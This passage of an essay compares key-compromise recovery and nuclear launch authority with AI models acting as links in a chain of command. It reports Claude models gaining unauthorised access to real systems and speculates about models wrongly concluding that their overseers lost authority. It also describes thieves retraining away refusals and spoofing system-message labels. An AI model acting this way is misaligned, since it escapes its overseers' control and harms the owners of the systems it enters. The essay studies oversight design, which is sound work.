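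The last step is to review everything approved between the break-in and the freeze. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates used to verify websites' identities, did this badly. It discovered a break-in in July 2011 and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed one for Google, which somebody then used against internet users in Iran. When this came out in late August, nobody could be sure how many other false certificates existed. Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

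It can also be hard to know how far back to check. Microsoft, for example, never learned when hackers had stolen its signing key. If a company has to check two years of approvals, at five each working day, it has about 2,500 to review. At ten minutes each, that is more than ten weeks' work for one person. Reviewers should begin with approvals that added an approver or created a key, since everything that person or key approved later is suspect too. An intruder can also backdate a signature to before the break-in. A copy of the log kept by another organisation would expose this.

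### How the internet protects its root key

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has been unusually open about its plans for recovery. Computers find a website by asking servers to translate its name into a numerical address, and digital signatures let them check that the answer is genuine. Each key in this system relies on another key above it, up to a single root key. Someone who stole the root key and could also interfere with network traffic could pass off false addresses as real.

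ICANN keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. In the design it launched in 2010, each site had seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and activating a device required three of seven smart cards. The cards stayed on site, in locked boxes inside a safe. Each volunteer took home the key to one box but couldn't get to the box alone. The devices were kept in a second safe, and no single employee could open both safes.

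About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony, streamed online, in which participants use the root key to sign the working keys that the company Verisign will use in the next quarter. Verisign sends its request electronically, and its representative then reads a fingerprint of the request aloud so that everyone can compare it with the one on the screen. ICANN therefore checks requests over a separate channel routinely, not only after a break-in.

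Each ceremony produces signatures for the coming quarter, which leaves time to deal with problems. In February 2020 the lock on a safe jammed, and the ceremony took place a few days late, after a locksmith drilled the safe open. In April, when the pandemic prevented travel, some volunteers posted their box keys to ICANN, and staff produced signatures for nine months instead of three.

If ICANN lost one site, the other would still have the root key and its own seven volunteers. If every device at both sites failed, ICANN would call on seven separate recovery holders around the world, any five of whom could decrypt a backup. These holders kept their shares outside the guarded sites, which is a good reason for a higher threshold. Suppose, as before, that each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unreachable. Moving from 3-of-7 to 5-of-7 cuts the chance of a wrongful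 recovery from 0.00026 to less than 0.0000001. It raises the chance of failing to recover from 0.000006 to 0.004, but ICANN would have weeks to act and could usually wait for a missing holder.

Theft would be harder to deal with than loss, because computers everywhere would go on trusting the stolen key. Under the standard rule for automatic updates, they accept a new root key only if a key they already trust has signed it and it has remained published for 30 days. This gives the real owner a month to notice a thief's substitute. But they drop an old key as soon as they receive a revocation signed with that key. The owner can therefore cancel a stolen key quickly, but installing a successor takes at least 30 days unless the computers have already accepted one.

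ICANN took more than two years to complete its first planned key replacement, from creating the new key in October 2016 to revoking the old one in January 2019. It postponed the change by a year because many servers did not seem ready. An AI company controls far fewer machines and could move faster, especially if it had already registered a spare key with them and kept it offline.

### What new keys cannot bring back

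A stolen root key becomes useless once computers stop trusting it, but stolen model weights keep working. New keys protect only what the intruder hasn't yet taken. An intruder who has an old encrypted copy of the company's files and the old key can still read that copy after the company re-encrypts its own.

After such a theft, the company can only try to limit what the thief does with the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can run its own copy on widely used programs and report the flaws before the thief exploits them. It can also warn cloud providers to look out for the model, though they won't see a thief who runs it on his own machines. Both measures depend on the company admitting the theft quickly, and a company worried about its customers and share price will be tempted to delay.

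### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training in California as a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. Crews could not determine this from the codes they check.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer doesn't need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and his career ended in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always put conditions on his willingness to launch. Hering denied this and said he would have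 followed a launch order, but that his conscience would have troubled him if nobody had told him what checks there were on the president.

The Air Force had a reasonable concern. If every launch officer could demand an explanation first, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and crews would second-guess the president while knowing much less. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that an individual soldier in a silo should not make this judgement.

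### Officials who stepped into the chain

In August 1974, during Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders not to act on unusual orders from the White House without checking with him. Newspapers carried a version of the story within weeks. No written order is publicly known, and accounts differ on whether he was worried about nuclear weapons or about Nixon using troops to stay in power.

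General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob attacked the US Capitol. According to a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told senior officers in the Pentagon's command centre to involve him in any launch order, whatever anyone else told them, and made each of them confirm it aloud. Milley told the Senate that he had been reviewing the procedures, that only the president could order a launch, and that he himself was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. In the journalists' account, he came close to making himself a second approver, though by his own account he was insisting on a step that already existed.

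No launch order ever tested either arrangement. A determined president might have bypassed both. Wellerstein concludes from published rules and testimony that a president can probably send an order by several routes, perhaps including a direct line to an individual commander.

### The submarine off Cuba

The best-known story of an officer preventing a nuclear launch is less certain than popular accounts suggest. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff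 of the submarine brigade, and B-59 surfaced.

Orlov's account doesn't establish the popular version, in which Arkhipov alone blocked a formal vote, and the captain of another submarine in the group doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired.

Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky, and Moscow had not ordered the use of the torpedo, so he was not a subordinate defying his country's leaders. If the story is broadly true, it supports having a second senior officer present more than letting junior officers overrule their country's leaders.

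### Refusing an order and taking over the chain

The main argument for refusal is that subordinates may be the last people who can stop a catastrophic order. When people worried about Donald Trump's judgement during his first term, a former head of Strategic Command and then its serving head said publicly that officers' duty to refuse unlawful orders applied to nuclear orders. Wellerstein doubts that this duty would be enough. The United States regards its nuclear war plans as compatible with the laws of war, so a rash order could well be lawful. He adds that mental illness is often subtle and methodical, so officers might not recognise it.

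The main argument against letting generals veto a strike is that nobody elected them. An officer who can hold up a strike may also be able to hold up an order to stand down. Wellerstein considers an informal veto perhaps the worst arrangement, because nobody can predict when officers would use it. He suspects that the tradition of civilian control would make them hesitate to use it in all but the most extreme cases. If so, the veto gives little protection against an order that is terrible but falls short of those cases.

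An officer who refuses to turn a key is easier to defend than an official who tells commanders to clear orders with him, as Schlesinger reportedly did. The officer withdraws only their own help and has to answer for it. Other crews can still launch, so the refusal may achieve nothing. The official changes what everyone else does, possibly in secret and without any legal authority.

A written rule would be better than either. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a committee of senior members of Congress approve any first use of nuclear weapons by majority vote. Wellerstein finds the committee unwieldy and warns that just asking for its approval could cause an international crisis. Bruce Blair proposed giving up the weapons that a country must launch quickly or lose, so that no president would have to decide in minutes. That would leave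 time for whatever check a country chose.

AI companies already have that time for most decisions, so they have little excuse for leaving their staff to improvise. They can write down in advance who may refuse an instruction, who outside management hears the objection, and what stays on hold until it has been heard.

### A model as a link in the chain

AI companies increasingly use models to write code, review changes and run computers. They therefore depend on those models somewhat as a president depends on launch crews, and a model can refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, makes a similar comparison. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials. If AI does that work instead, an important check could disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude to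 refuse such help even when Anthropic asks for it.

Claude is supposed to accept correction and shutdown from its legitimate overseers, but not to obey whoever gains control of its weights or training. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown.

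OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), deals mainly with whose instructions take priority. "Root" rules are at the top. They come only from the document and its policies, and no message can override them. System messages from OpenAI come next, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the rules users and developers can't override are mostly prohibitions.

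OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said that models need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section tells the model to stay correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also flag any evidence that its oversight has been compromised.

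This order of authority relies on labels that the model can't verify. Software outside the model marks each message as coming from OpenAI, a developer or a user. A thief running the weights on their own machines could write any instruction and label it as a system message from OpenAI. The model would be like a launch crew without a sealed card, unable to check whether an order was real. Only the root rules would still stand in the thief's way, to the extent that training had built them into the weights.

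### Why a model should not fight back

Passivity limits the damage when a model is wrong about who controls it. Suppose a model has a billion conversations, 1,000 of them with thieves. It recognises 99% of the thieves but wrongly suspects one in every 1,000 legitimate users. If it refuses everyone it suspects, it will turn away 990 thieves and about a million legitimate users. Those refusals would be a nuisance, but far less harmful than sabotaging a million innocent users.

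Anthropic also wants to keep the rules clear. If the rules sometimes allowed a model to deceive people or escape, anyone who caught it doing so would first have to work out whether the rules allowed it in that case. OpenAI similarly says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model substitutes its own judgement for people's when it privately decides what they "really" want or what society should choose.

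Attackers could also exploit a model that was allowed to resist. Someone who convinced a network-defence model that criminals had taken over its company could turn the model against the company. The same lie would only make a passive model stop working. That could still leave the network exposed, but the company could switch to a backup.

Passivity leaves a real usurper in place. A warning of the kind OpenAI asks for could help, but only if it reaches someone the usurper doesn't control. The company would have to set up a channel for such warnings beforehand, perhaps to a regulator, and limit what a model could send through it.

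### Retraining and mistaken loyalty

Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that a thief who has the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals, so refusals are a weak defence against a capable thief. They should be more useful against a rogue executive, because retraining a model inside the company takes staff, computing time and approvals that other people might notice.

Even there, the executive could look for a model without the same training. *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document. OpenAI likewise says that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, according to KIberblick.

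A model may also reason its way to the wrong conclusion. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for a test, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that reasons this way might also convince itself that its overseers have lost their authority, particularly if they are about to stop its work.

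The model might instead mistake a real theft for a test, since researchers stage such scenarios. The new Model Spec partly addresses this with an instruction to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that the instruction should cover all effects, not just side effects.

Sometimes people disagree about who is in charge. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was returning with a largely new board. The old board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but a model that considered the employees' views might have sided with Altman. In such a dispute, a model would do least harm by continuing its routine work and refusing anything that could settle the matter, such as giving one side the model's weights or locking the other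 out. Human employees might split over an order like that, but thousands of copies of the same model would probably all respond in the same way, so if one wrongly obeyed, the others would be unlikely to stop it.
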